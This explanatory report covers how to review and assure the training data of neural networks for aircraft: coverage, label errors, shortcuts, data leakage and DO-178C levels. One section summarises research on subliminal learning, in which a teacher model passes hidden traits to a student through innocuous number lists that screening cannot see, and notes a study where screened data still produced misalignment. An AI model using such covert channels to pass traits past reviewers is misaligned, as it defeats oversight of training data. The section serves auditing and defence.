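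If the parts are too coarse, the links become useless. For example, if 40,000 images belong to a single part called "bad weather", somebody could delete every image of snow and the part would still look well filled. Parts that are too fine will mostly be empty or contain a single image, and no realistic amount of collecting will fill them. Aravantinos and Diehl expect that engineers may only be able to choose the right level of detail after they have some of the data, and they allow changes to the model at that stage. This is practical, but it also lets developers define the parts to fit the images they already have. A reviewer should ask for the earlier versions of the model and the reasons for each change.

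These links are easier to make for some kinds of data than for others. Agogino and colleagues note that engineers can readily trace inputs such as airspeed and altitude to the operational design domain, because each input is itself one of the domain's conditions. For images, they call traceability a known gap. Pixels don't directly record that the surface is wet, so a person or another program has to add that information and may get it wrong.

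### Counting combinations

The airport-sign developers might choose these conditions:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Time of day | Day, dusk, night |
| Surface | Dry, wet, snow-covered |
| Sign | Six types |

There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 216 full combinations. Developers who cannot fill them all might settle for every pair of values, such as fog with night, or night with "No Entry". The number of pairs is

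4×3 + 4×3 + 4×6 + 3×3 + 3×6 + 3×6 = 93

Covering the pairs takes few images because each image contains six pairs. A carefully chosen set of 24 images can include all 93 pairs, but it would leave 192 of the 216 full combinations empty.

Pair coverage is a reasonable target if each failure depends on only one or two conditions. But a network might fail only when the lights of a "No Entry" sign reflect off a wet surface at night. The dataset might contain "No Entry" signs at night on dry surfaces, "No Entry" signs on wet surfaces by day, and other signs on wet surfaces at night. All three pairs would then count as covered, even though no image showed all three conditions together.

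The number of full combinations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a classifier for 43 types of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 full combinations but only 1,107 pairs of values. A systematic check might find that there is no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot have complete data, and ask developers to explain why the gaps are not a problem.

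An empty cell in such a table means the developers have no example of that combination. The network may still have learned to handle it well from similar images. The reviewer has to find out whether the combination is impossible, rare or forgotten. For example, a taxiway can be almost dry in the first minute of a shower, so rain on a dry surface may occur even though it seems impossible. Excluding it would remove 18 of the 216 combinations.

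A full cell proves only that some images exist. At 20 images a second, 500 images could come from filming one sign for 25 seconds. The reviewer still has to check how many different signs, airports and days the images cover, and whether the labels are right.

The table cannot show that a factor is missing, because an omitted factor has no cells. Suppose the airport-sign dataset fills all 216 cells, but somebody then notices that every sign in it is lit. Adding "lit or unlit" as a factor doubles the number of cells to 432, and coverage falls from 100% to 50% although the images are the same. Agogino and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own definition of completeness, which assumes that engineers have already identified all the relevant characteristics.

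They also describe a way to measure how well a dataset covers written requirements, provided that engineers have expressed these in a formal language. For the rule "if the sign is 'No Entry' and the aircraft is moving, warn the crew", the dataset needs, roughly, examples in which each condition makes a difference: a moving aircraft at a "No Entry" sign, a moving aircraft at some other sign, and a stationary aircraft at a "No Entry" sign. This resembles modified condition/decision coverage for code. A program can work out which examples are missing, so the developers know what to add.

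### Comparing proportions

A dataset can contain every combination and still have far too many examples of one and too few of another. In Picard and colleagues' example, a program sorts the images by the sun's elevation and compares the result with the proportions in the specification. No category may be off by more than 10%, but it is unclear from the published procedure whether this means a tenth of the specified share or ten percentage points. If 8% of the images should have the sun below 10 degrees, the first reading allows between 7.2% and 8.8%, while the second allows a dataset with no such images.

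Checking one factor at a time can also hide a gap. Suppose an aircraft does half of its taxiing at night and a fifth of it in rain, and rain is equally likely at any hour. A dataset of 1,000 images with 500 taken at night and 200 in rain matches both proportions. About 100 of the images should show rain at night, but the dataset could have none.

| | Expected | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Day, no rain | 400 | 300 |
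| Day, rain | 100 | 200 |
| Night, no rain | 400 | 500 |
| Night, rain | 100 | 0 |

Agogino and colleagues suggest measuring how well the distribution of the data fits the one in the operational design domain. A common measure for counts is

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

For each factor separately, χ² is zero. For the four combinations it is 25 + 100 + 25 + 100 = 250, whereas a random sample with the right proportions would give a value above 7.8 only about one time in 20. But in a very large dataset, even a harmless difference gives a high value, so engineers have to decide how large a difference they can accept.

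Agogino and colleagues also mention the coverage ratio, which is the share of a dataset that lies inside the operational design domain. It is useful for finding images that fall outside the domain. But its name is misleading, because a dataset of only clear daytime images could score 100%.

### Keeping the datasets apart

A test can be far too easy if its images come from the same video as the training images. Suppose the taxiing camera films a sign for 10 seconds at 20 images a second, and a program assigns a random fifth of the 200 images to the test set. About 96% of those test images will have been taken a twentieth of a second before or after a training image. The network can score well by remembering that particular sign. Picard and colleagues warn that such a split leads to over-optimistic results. The developers could avoid this by assigning each whole taxi run to one dataset.

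Separate runs at the same airport still share signs, so a stricter project might use different airports. Hawkins and colleagues say the degree of independence should match how critical the network is. For a medical network, this could mean taking test data from other hospitals, or giving the testing to another team or organisation.

Agogino and colleagues require the test data to be independent of the training data but to follow the same distribution, and these two conditions can conflict. If all the training airports are in deserts and all the test airports are in mountains, the datasets are independent but their distributions differ. A poor test result would be a useful warning but not a fair estimate of the failure rate at desert airports.

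### Eighteen metrics

Most of the checks described so far have to be designed for each project. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, gives general formulas for 18 properties of data. ETSI tried them on two public datasets, one with 20,631 rows of simulated sensor readings from 100 jet engines and the other with 32,561 records from the 1994 US census.

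| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of expected values that are present | Engines 100%, census 99.1% |
| Accuracy | Share of values that are correct | Engines 100% |
| Reliability | How much readings vary over time | Engines 0.051% |
| Precision | Share of values in the required format | Engines 100% |
| Availability | Share of expected readings that exist | Engines 100% |
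| Timeliness | Share of data that arrives in time | Engines 99.4%, with simulated delays |
| Integrity | Average of completeness, accuracy and consistency | Engines 100% |
| Measurement bias | Average difference from the expected value | Engines +2.5, for one sensor on one engine |
| Traceability | Share of required documentation that exists | Engines 75% |
| Redundancy | Unnecessary repetition | Engines: three sensors carried no information |
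| Uniqueness | Share of records that are not duplicates | Census 99.93% |
| Consistency | Share of records without contradictions | Census 100% |
| Coverage | Share of required categories that are present | Census 100% |
| Label quality | Share of labels that are correct | Census 100% |
| Representation bias | Ratio between two groups' rates of a good outcome | Census 0.36 |
| Anonymity | Smallest group of people who share the same identifying details | Census: one person |
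| Confidentiality | Share of sensitive records with protection | Census 0% |
| Lineage | Share of important data with a documented history | Not tried |

*18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group that developed the metrics also built an open-source tool to calculate them. The perfect scores mean less than they appear to. For accuracy, ETSI counted how many of 192 readings from one temperature sensor on one engine fell within three standard deviations of their own average. A sensor that always read 50 degrees too high would pass that test. The report also gives the unit as degrees Celsius in one place and degrees Rankine in another, which is a large discrepancy because 642 °R is only about 84 °C.

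To check label quality, ETSI examined the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 and confirmed that they were all labeled as having income above $50,000. The score of 100% is therefore based on fewer than one record in 200. The coverage score means that each of five racial categories appears in the data, even if only one person is in a category.

The names of these properties can also mislead, because sources define them differently. An airport-sign dataset with no snow would be complete in ETSI's sense as long as no values were missing. AMLAS's completeness is closer to what ETSI calls coverage. The representation bias of 0.36 is the share of women recorded as high earners in the census data (10.9%) divided by the share of men (30.6%). Under ETSI's guideline, a ratio below 0.8 often indicates bias. But if the records accurately reflect American incomes in 1994, the data is representative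 in Agogino and colleagues' sense, even though someone who wanted a fair hiring tool could have good reason to reject it.

ETSI acknowledges that many of the metrics need information from outside the dataset, such as true values, system logs or documentation. A program can calculate the scores, but someone has to supply that information and decide what score is good enough. According to StandICT.eu's *Data quality part 220 sensor data quality measurement*, an international standard for sensor data defines the measures but not the values that separate good quality from poor.

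Neither trial involved training a network, so the results do not show whether a dataset with better scores produces a better network. Researchers would have to train networks on datasets with different scores and compare the networks' failures. The runway networks in GE's report suggest that coverage does not reliably predict performance, since even the one trained on plenty of night images did much worse at night than by day.

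### Filling gaps with synthetic data

Developers sometimes cannot collect enough real examples because collecting them would be too dangerous or expensive, or because the system does not exist yet. AMLAS then requires them to extend the dataset by altering real examples or by using a substitute such as a simulator.

Hawkins and colleagues describe a cancer classifier that must tolerate X-ray images rotated by up to 15 degrees. Developers can rotate each image in one-degree steps, which gives 30 extra copies if they turn it both ways. The copies do not add any patients, so they should all stay in the same dataset as the original. If a label marks a region of the image, that region has to rotate with the image. Other alterations can make a label wrong. The helicopter's developers can safely mirror a picture of a wire, but mirroring an airport sign reverses its letters and makes its arrow point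 the other way.

Developers who generate data with a simulator should record its settings so that others can reproduce the data. The simulator may also need its own approval, similar to tool qualification under DO-178C, in which developers show that they can rely on a software tool. Because every simulation simplifies reality, developers have to identify the differences between the two and show that they do not matter for safety. For example, a simulator might draw falling rain convincingly but leave out the drops on the camera lens.

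A program can compare the brightness or contrast of real and synthetic images, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that experts inspect a random sample of the synthetic ones to judge whether they are credible. Neither check is conclusive, because a network may respond to details that people do not notice. If developers count real and synthetic images of heavy rain together in the stop-sign data, that part of the coverage table looks full, even though the network may have learned mainly the simulator's version of rain. It is safer to count them separately and keep some of the real heavy-rain images for testing.

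### Recording what is still missing

Some discrepancies will remain. Nobody can film a real child running in front of a fast car, for example. AMLAS allows such gaps if the developers justify them, and a reviewer has to judge whether the reasons are good enough. The stop-sign example includes three that deserve a closer look:

- The images came from a different camera from the one on the vehicle. The developers' justification is that the resolution is identical and the performance "comparable". A reviewer should ask whether that includes performance in poor light.
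- The developers collected the images in Germany, so they plan to remove any signs that do not exist on British roads. But most of the remaining signs will be on the right-hand side of the road, while most British signs are on the left. Deleting images cannot correct that.
- The data contained too few examples of some wildlife warning signs, so the developers merged these signs into a single class. The original requirement was for an equal number of examples of every sign in the Highway Code, and the dataset passes only because the developers changed what they were counting. A network trained on it cannot tell a warning about deer from one about wild horses. If the vehicle does not need to know the difference, the engineers should change the component's requirements to match. If it does, they still need more photographs.

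## What can a review of the data fail to find?

A network can learn the wrong thing from a dataset that meets every written requirement. Reviewers miss such faults partly because they rarely have time to look at every item. They inspect a sample instead, which supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to.

### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the airport-sign developers require at most 1% of the labels to be wrong. As with failure-free trials of a finished network, a reviewer who picks 299 labels at random and finds no mistake can claim with 95% confidence that the dataset meets the requirement. A plan that tolerates one mistake needs a larger sample. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding at most one mistake among n labels is

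(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

For p = 0.01, this probability first drops below 5% at n = 473. The reviewer has to choose the plan in advance. Someone who stops at 299 labels if they find no mistakes, but carries on to 473 if they find one, would accept a dataset with 1% wrong labels about 7.6% of the time. Both plans also assume that the reviewer notices every wrong label. A reviewer who overlooks half of them would need to check 598 labels and find no mistakes, instead of 299.

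The airport-sign dataset covers four kinds of weather at three times of day, which makes 12 operating conditions. Suppose snow at night accounts for 2% of the labels, and 30% of those are wrong because snow hides parts of the signs. If all the other labels are right, the overall error rate is 0.6%. The claim that at most 1% of the labels are wrong is then true, even though 30% of the labels for snowy nights are wrong. A pooled sample of 299 labels would include about six from snowy nights, and it would have a one-in-six chance of containing no wrong labels.

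To make the claim for each condition, the reviewer has to read 299 labels in each, or 3,588 in all. If all of these labels must be correct to pass, a dataset with a bad condition has at most a 5% chance of passing. But good datasets will often fail too. A dataset with one wrong label in 1,000 throughout has only about a 3% chance of passing. Allowing one mistake per condition raises that chance to 36%, but the reviewer then has to read 5,676 labels to keep the 5% limit.

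None of these figures is a failure rate for the network. A network can miss a sign in fog even if all its training labels were right, and it may answer correctly despite a few wrong labels because the right ones outnumber them. In the qualification data, wrong labels distort the measured failure rate. If 1% of these labels are wrong, a perfect network scores 99%, while a network that has learned the labellers' mistakes could score 100%. An engineer therefore cannot use these labels to show a failure rate of one in 1,000.

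### Wrong labels and missing ones

Popular datasets contain more mistakes than that. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten datasets of images, text and sound for wrong labels. A program compared each label with the prediction of a model that had not trained on that item, and flagged the most suspicious cases. Five online workers then judged each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged only a random sample of the flagged items. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

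On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, and was 5.83% for ImageNet's validation set. The true rates could be higher, because nobody checked the items that the program had not flagged. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the networks. But on the mislabelled images, larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, which raised their scores when they were measured against the original labels.

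A newer audit found that a different kind of mistake was more common. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled four datasets in which every object should have a box and a class. People marked each possible object in three rounds, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people chose the class of each object. Experts then checked a set of images and counted the visible objects that still had no label.

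| Dataset | Visible objects without a label, originally | After relabelling | Original labels with the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (street scenes) | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 11.1% | 3.8% | 0.1% |

A reviewer who samples 299 labels would find almost none of these errors, because a sample of labels cannot include a missing one. The reviewer has to sample whole images and search each one for unlabelled objects. KITTI's figure overstates the problem, because its makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled and most of the missing objects are small. But small objects matter for the helicopter, whose network has to find thin wires at a distance. An unlabelled wire in the training images trains the network to treat wires as background.

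As in the 2021 study, the new labels changed the networks' scores but left their ranking largely the same. Many label errors are therefore tolerable when a researcher only wants to pick the best of several networks, but not when a regulator needs to know how often one network fails.

Programs that look for label errors can still miss many of them. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann, 2025) reports that even the best methods miss up to 66% of the errors in images with several objects.

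### When labellers disagree

Some labels identified as wrong have no single correct replacement. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 2,916 errors in ImageNet, but a majority of workers agreed on the program's alternative label for only 1,428 of them. A majority thought both labels fitted in 597 cases and neither in 293, and the workers reached no majority in the other 598. They failed to reach a majority more often on film reviews, with none for 552 of the 725 errors in a dataset that sorts reviews into positive and negative.

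Labellers also tend to agree with labels that have already been suggested. In the 2026 audit, people classified objects with and without a proposed class. On Pascal VOC and on COCO's kitchen objects, they chose the proposed class more often when they could see it, while on KITTI the effect was weak or absent. A reviewer who checks labels by reading them next to the images may have the same bias, and would do better to label the sample without seeing the existing labels.

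A majority vote can also produce the wrong label. Suppose 60% of qualified people would call a blurred line in an image a wire. A panel of three will vote "no wire" about 35% of the time, and a panel of 11 about 25% of the time. If the project keeps only images on which all three people agree, it discards 72% of cases like this one, and doubtful wires become rarer in the training data than in the real world. The 2026 audit kept the share of votes for each class as a "soft label". Developers can use these labels in training, and reviewers can use them to find images that an expert should check.

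### Shortcuts

A reviewer can find a wrong label by looking at one image. Other faults exist only across many items, each of which may be correct. For example, if every "No Entry" sign in the training data has an orange barrier beside it, the network may learn a shortcut and rely on the barrier to identify the sign.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a shortcut in a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A network had to detect several conditions, including pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a drain, and 80% of the test images with a collapsed lung also showed a drain. The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without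 it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Images with a collapsed lung | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

A network trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had learned to associate the condition with the drains used to treat it, so it did worst on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. A reviewer could have confirmed the label of every image with a drain and noticed nothing wrong. A program comparing recorded facts could not have found the association either, because the dataset did not record drains. A radiologist discovered it by studying the network's mistakes, and then labelled the drains by hand. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) also found, across two chest X-ray collections, that a network was more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was visible.

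An association in the data does not prove that a network will use it. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers trained networks on recordings in which a background sound accompanied the sound to be recognised. For four of the five target sounds, these networks detected the target more often when the background was present than networks trained on clean recordings did. But pairing dog sounds with clock sounds produced no evidence of a shortcut. A data reviewer who finds a suspicious pairing therefore has reason to test the network with and without it, but cannot yet conclude that the network relies on it.

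### Copies that are hard to recognise

Developers who keep their development and qualification data apart can still have the same image in both, particularly if the images come from the internet. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) compared seven collections by converting each image into a list of numbers and measuring how closely the lists matched. It found that 10.67% of the test images from OpenImages, a public collection, had copies or near-copies in LAION, a collection of about 400 million images for training large models.

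A model trained on LAION correctly classified 67.65% of the ImageNet validation images that have a near-identical copy in LAION, compared with 53.54% of the rest. Images that people copy often might also be easier to recognise, so the copies may not explain the whole gap. But a second result supports the suspicion that networks memorise training images. Some of ImageNet's validation images have near-copies in its own training set, often with a different label. A standard network correctly classified 96% of these images when the labels matched and 31% when they did not, so copies can lower a score as well as raise it.

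Ramos and colleagues set the threshold for their search high to avoid false alarms. In a trial, the search recognised only 16% of altered copies, such as rotated or recoloured images, so their totals are minimum figures. Exact copies are much easier to find, but they can still go unnoticed if nobody checks for them. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) reports that 93.45% of the validation images in one public mapping challenge were also in its training set.

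Two images can have the same correct answer without looking alike. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined networks that draw a map of the nearby road from a car's sensors. The main dataset, nuScenes, contains 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore, and its makers placed each drive entirely in the training, validation or test set. That split works for detecting other vehicles, because they move. But the cars often returned to the same streets, so 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples were within five metres of a training sample. A network could score well by recognising the street and reproducing its map from the training data. When the researchers split the data by location instead, some methods' scores fell by more than 45 points on a 100-point scale.

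Whether two images count as duplicates depends on the task. Two photographs of the same taxiway on different days may be different enough for a network that detects vehicles, but not for one that locates painted lines. Some developers split their data without considering this. An engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described pooling the images from all the test vehicles and splitting them at random.

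### Conditions nobody listed

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also measured how much worse a network can perform on a condition missing from the developers' list. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994, but it had learned from a single label, "fracture". A radiologist divided the 643 test cases with a fracture by location and appearance. The network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which doctors need more help with than the obvious ones. The 90.0% figure is less precise because only 38 fractures were subtle, but these made up 6% of the fracture cases and about a third of the misses.

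The radiologist could list only the types of fracture they thought of, and a new treatment or disease could make the list out of date. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried grouping test images automatically by the network's internal numbers, then comparing the groups with the most and fewest errors. This worked well for collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the worst group and 84% in the best, so someone looking through the groups would have had a good chance of noticing the pattern. The same method did not usefully separate the known types in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

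*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason such grouping can fail. During training, a network tends to learn to ignore differences that don't matter for the answer, such as small variations in how a machine took the image. Those differences may then disappear from the network's internal numbers even though they still affect performance. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models much newer than the networks of 2019 also fail on particular findings despite good average scores.

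### Data that looks harmless

In all these cases, a reviewer who knew what to look for could at least have seen it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect, in *Subliminal Learning*, where that no longer holds. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
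3. They take a fresh copy of the original model, the student, and train it further on these lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names owls more frequently than before, although it trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues asked other models to examine the data, and none could identify the trait.

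They found the effect when teacher and student came from the same original model, and offered a mathematical reason. A simplified version is short. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its preference. If J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

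Δ = η JᵀJδ, so that δ · Δ = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

Training therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. This result no longer follows if the student has different starting weights, because its J is then different. The argument applies to a teacher that acquired its preference through a little extra training, and the effect also appears in experiments with such teachers. Giving the teacher an instruction does not change its weights, so a preference that comes from an instruction needs a further explanation.

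Replications have had mixed results. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) obtained a meaningful effect from instructed teachers in only one of four models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect but found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They attributed it to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later showed that LoRA was not the underlying cause. When they trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with all its weights trained named the cat 3% of the time, and one with the smallest possible addition did so 87% of the time. But other ways of restricting how much a student can change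 also strengthened the effect, as did using more lists. The effect still occurs when all the weights are trained, but it requires far more data.

The teacher and student do not strictly need to share a starting point either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small language models that differ in known ways. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student did, compared with 19% when the two had different starting weights and had received their original training text in a different order. Among those students, the typical effect fell from 35 percentage points to less than one.

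The link between particular numbers and owls is probably an accident of the model's weights, which a human reader has no way to know. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared. If the signal depended on meaning, as when a cat-loving model writes more nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal can be quite simple. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in one family of models, though only 5% to 36% in another. An auditor could count those frequencies, but the counts would not show which animal the teacher preferred.

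Apart from a small demonstration with handwritten digits, these experiments used language models, and none tested a network that reads runway images. But the effect can cross from text to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) started from a model that handles both text and images and trained 56 students on number lists alone. In 53 of them, the internal representations of unrelated photographs shifted towards the teacher's favourite animal, colour or other trait. The shift was about as large when the teacher had a strong dislike of the thing as when it had a strong preference for it. In an aircraft project, the risk would arise where one model labels or generates the training data for another, especially if both began as copies of the same model.

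In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, a study done at the AI company Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that the model behaves against its developers' intentions.

### Records, trial runs and tests

The history of the data can sometimes reveal a fault that its content cannot. A provenance record lists where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards. For an airport image, that includes the aircraft, camera, place and time, as well as who labelled it and how they voted. For a generated item, it includes the model, its version, the weights it started from and every instruction it received. The owl-loving teacher's number lists look like any others, but a record of the instruction in step 1 would distinguish them. A program could also have used recorded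 positions to find the nuScenes samples within five metres of each other.

The record may have to cover the training data of teacher models as well. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers to prefer bears using documents that stated the preference at the end, and others using documents that stated it at the beginning. The two groups showed about the same preference, but the second passed on much less of it to their students. The researchers conclude that understanding what a teacher transmits requires examining its training data too. A developer who buys labels from a company that uses a commercial model may be unable to obtain that model's training data. A record also contains only what someone decided to write down. Even one that traced every chest X-ray to its scanner might have omitted whether the patient had a chest drain.

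A second reply is to train one network on the suspect data and another on comparison data from an ordinary source, then look for differences. The trial must closely resemble the real training. Feng and colleagues' 3% and 87% came from the same lists, so an auditor who chose the wrong method would have concluded that the lists were harmless. Shrinking the trial to save money is also risky, because a small trial may show little effect. For animals and colours, the average shift in Amjith and colleagues' image representations was 0.81% of the distance to the trait after 10,000 lists and 5.44% after 100,000.

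The auditor can examine the trial network's weights as well as its answers. Amjith and colleagues translated the change in a student's weights into the words it made more likely, and could identify nearly every student's hidden trait without access to the training data. Their students had small LoRA additions and traits that could be described in a word or two, such as "purple", so the method may work less well for a fault like "misses wires at dusk". Hadley and Gultepe looked for a warning before any training by calculating the direction in which the data would push the original model. This direction correlated with the teacher's bias when they had created that bias by adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal numbers.

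Finally, developers can test the network they intend to use, but a test in the wrong setting can miss the fault. Nief and colleagues trained a student on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a standard opening instruction that named the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals when given the same instruction, in 13.0% when given no instruction, and in 0.9% when the instruction named it Qwen. The wording of the question also matters. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the relevant animal when given everyday requests, such as writing a short story. Testers therefore need to reproduce the exact conditions of use and examine ordinary behaviour as well as the behaviour they suspect.

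## At which assurance levels must an aircraft network's data be reviewed?

DO-178C has no objective specifically for training data, so whether a reviewer has to examine the data depends on where the developers place it in the chain of requirements. The choice matters most at level D, where DO-178C has objectives for high-level requirements but none for low-level ones. The system that reads airport signs and warns a taxiing crew about "No Entry" signs could be at this level, as long as the pilots are also looking for the signs.

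### Training before the software project starts

Dmitriev and colleagues checked each DO-178C objective to find out whether a network could gain approval at level D under existing standards. They considered only networks whose weights stay frozen in service. Their result depends on their choice to give the software team a trained network as its low-level requirements, which means the team never needs the training images.

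The arrangement follows an example in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development. The written requirements the system designers used to build the model count as the high-level requirements. For the sign reader, one might be "The software shall report a 'No Entry' sign in at least 90% of images taken within 50 metres of it."

Of the 26 objectives at level D, 13 concern development and verification. The table gives them in simplified form.

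| Objective at level D | How a developer would meet it for the network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements exist | The written system requirements serve as high-level requirements |
| Safety assessors receive any derived high-level requirements | As for ordinary software |
| A software architecture exists | The network is a single component, and the software around it needs an ordinary architecture |
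| The team has produced the program and loaded it into the aircraft's computer | As for ordinary software |
| High-level requirements comply with system requirements | Automatic, because they are the same sentences |
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | People review the sentences |
| High-level requirements trace to system requirements | Automatic, for the same reason |
| The program complies with the high-level requirements | Tests with normal inputs |
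| The program is robust | Tests with abnormal inputs |
| The program works on the aircraft's computer | Tests on that computer |
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | Reviewers compare the tests with the sentences |
| Software of different levels stays isolated | Excluded, because all the software is at level D |
| Parameter files are correct and complete | Excluded, because the weights are not in such a file |

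None of these objectives requires anyone to examine the training data, trace a weight or measure code coverage. Developers have to trace weights and measure coverage only from level C up, where the objectives for low-level requirements and source code begin. The other 13 objectives at level D cover planning, configuration management, quality assurance and contact with the regulator. Dmitriev and colleagues think developers can meet these for a network at any level, although keeping control of very large datasets may take special care.

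The two exclusions at the bottom of the table could easily stop applying. If the sign reader shares a computer with level B software, the developer has to show that the two stay isolated. If the airline wants to update the network by loading a new file of weights, that file counts as a parameter file, and the developer has to verify it even at level D, which is a problem for a large network. To avoid this, the developer has to make the weights part of the program, so every retrained network requires a new version of the software.

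The result also holds if engineers build the network into a programmable chip. At level D, the guidance for airborne hardware requires neither traceability of low-level requirements nor coverage of the code that describes the chip. The existing guidance for graphics processors deals only with cockpit displays, but it adds no objectives at level D.

### What the tests have to do at level D

Without a review of the training data, the level D case depends heavily on tests against the written requirements. For the sign reader, normal inputs would be labelled images from inside the operational design domain. Abnormal inputs might include a sign half covered by snow or a black image from a failed camera. The team also has to run the program on the aircraft's own computer.

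The weak point at level D is the quality of the tests, because the only objective for checking the verification work is that tests cover the high-level requirements. Suppose the team tests the 90% requirement on 500 clear daytime photographs. The requirement does not mention weather or darkness, so a reviewer could accept that the tests cover it. The level D objectives also don't require anyone to check the labels on those photographs.

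The team can close much of this gap by writing a more specific requirement. If the requirement specifies "by day, at dusk and at night, in clear weather, rain, fog and snow", a reviewer can see when the tests include no night images. Reviewing the high-level requirements for accuracy and consistency does not guarantee that anyone will add those conditions, because a requirement can be accurate without mentioning snow.

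### Moving the data changes the answer

Developers could also treat the same images as low-level or high-level requirements, or write separate requirements for their contents. In the table below, "stated" marks a conclusion that Dmitriev and colleagues draw. "Inferred" marks what follows from applying the assurance levels they give for ordinary requirements to the other options.

| Placement | Level D | Level C | Levels A and B |
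|---|---|---|---|
| Training outside the software project, with the trained network as low-level requirements | No check of the data (stated) | No check of the development data (inferred). If tests replace a review of the network, someone must verify that the test data is correct and complete (stated) | As at level C, with some checks by independent people (inferred) |
| Data as low-level requirements | No check of the data (inferred) | Compliance with the high-level requirements, accuracy, consistency and traceability (inferred) | The same checks, some of them by independent people (inferred) |
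| Data as high-level requirements | Compliance with the system requirements, accuracy, consistency and traceability (inferred) | Also verifiability, conformity to standards and accuracy of algorithms (inferred) | Also compatibility with the aircraft's computer. Independent people check compliance, accuracy and consistency (inferred) |
| Written high-level requirements about the data | The same checks as in the row above, but of the sentences. No objective compares the dataset with them (inferred) | More checks of the sentences (inferred) | More checks of the sentences, some by independent people (inferred) |

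The condition about test data appears under level C because the objectives for low-level requirements start there, though Dmitriev and colleagues do not name a level for it. The condition comes from DO-331, which lets developers run a model on test cases as evidence in place of some reviews, provided they also verify the test cases. Even then, the problems of traceability and coverage remain, so Dmitriev and colleagues do not extend their result to level C.

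If the data counts as high-level requirements, reviewers of the sign reader must examine the data itself at level D. They check compliance by comparing the images with the system requirement to warn about "No Entry" signs, and may notice that the dataset has no night images. They check accuracy and consistency by looking for wrong labels and for matching images with different labels. They check traceability by linking each image to the requirement it serves. In the 2022 arrangement, compliance and traceability were automatic because the same sentences served as both system and high-level requirements.

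At level D, tests must cover the high-level requirements, so if every training image is a high-level requirement, full coverage means running the network on its own training images. A network that had only memorised those images would pass, while one that handled new images well could fail because it got a single blurred training image wrong. Developers would have to agree with the regulator on another definition of coverage, such as tests for every combination of weather and time of day.

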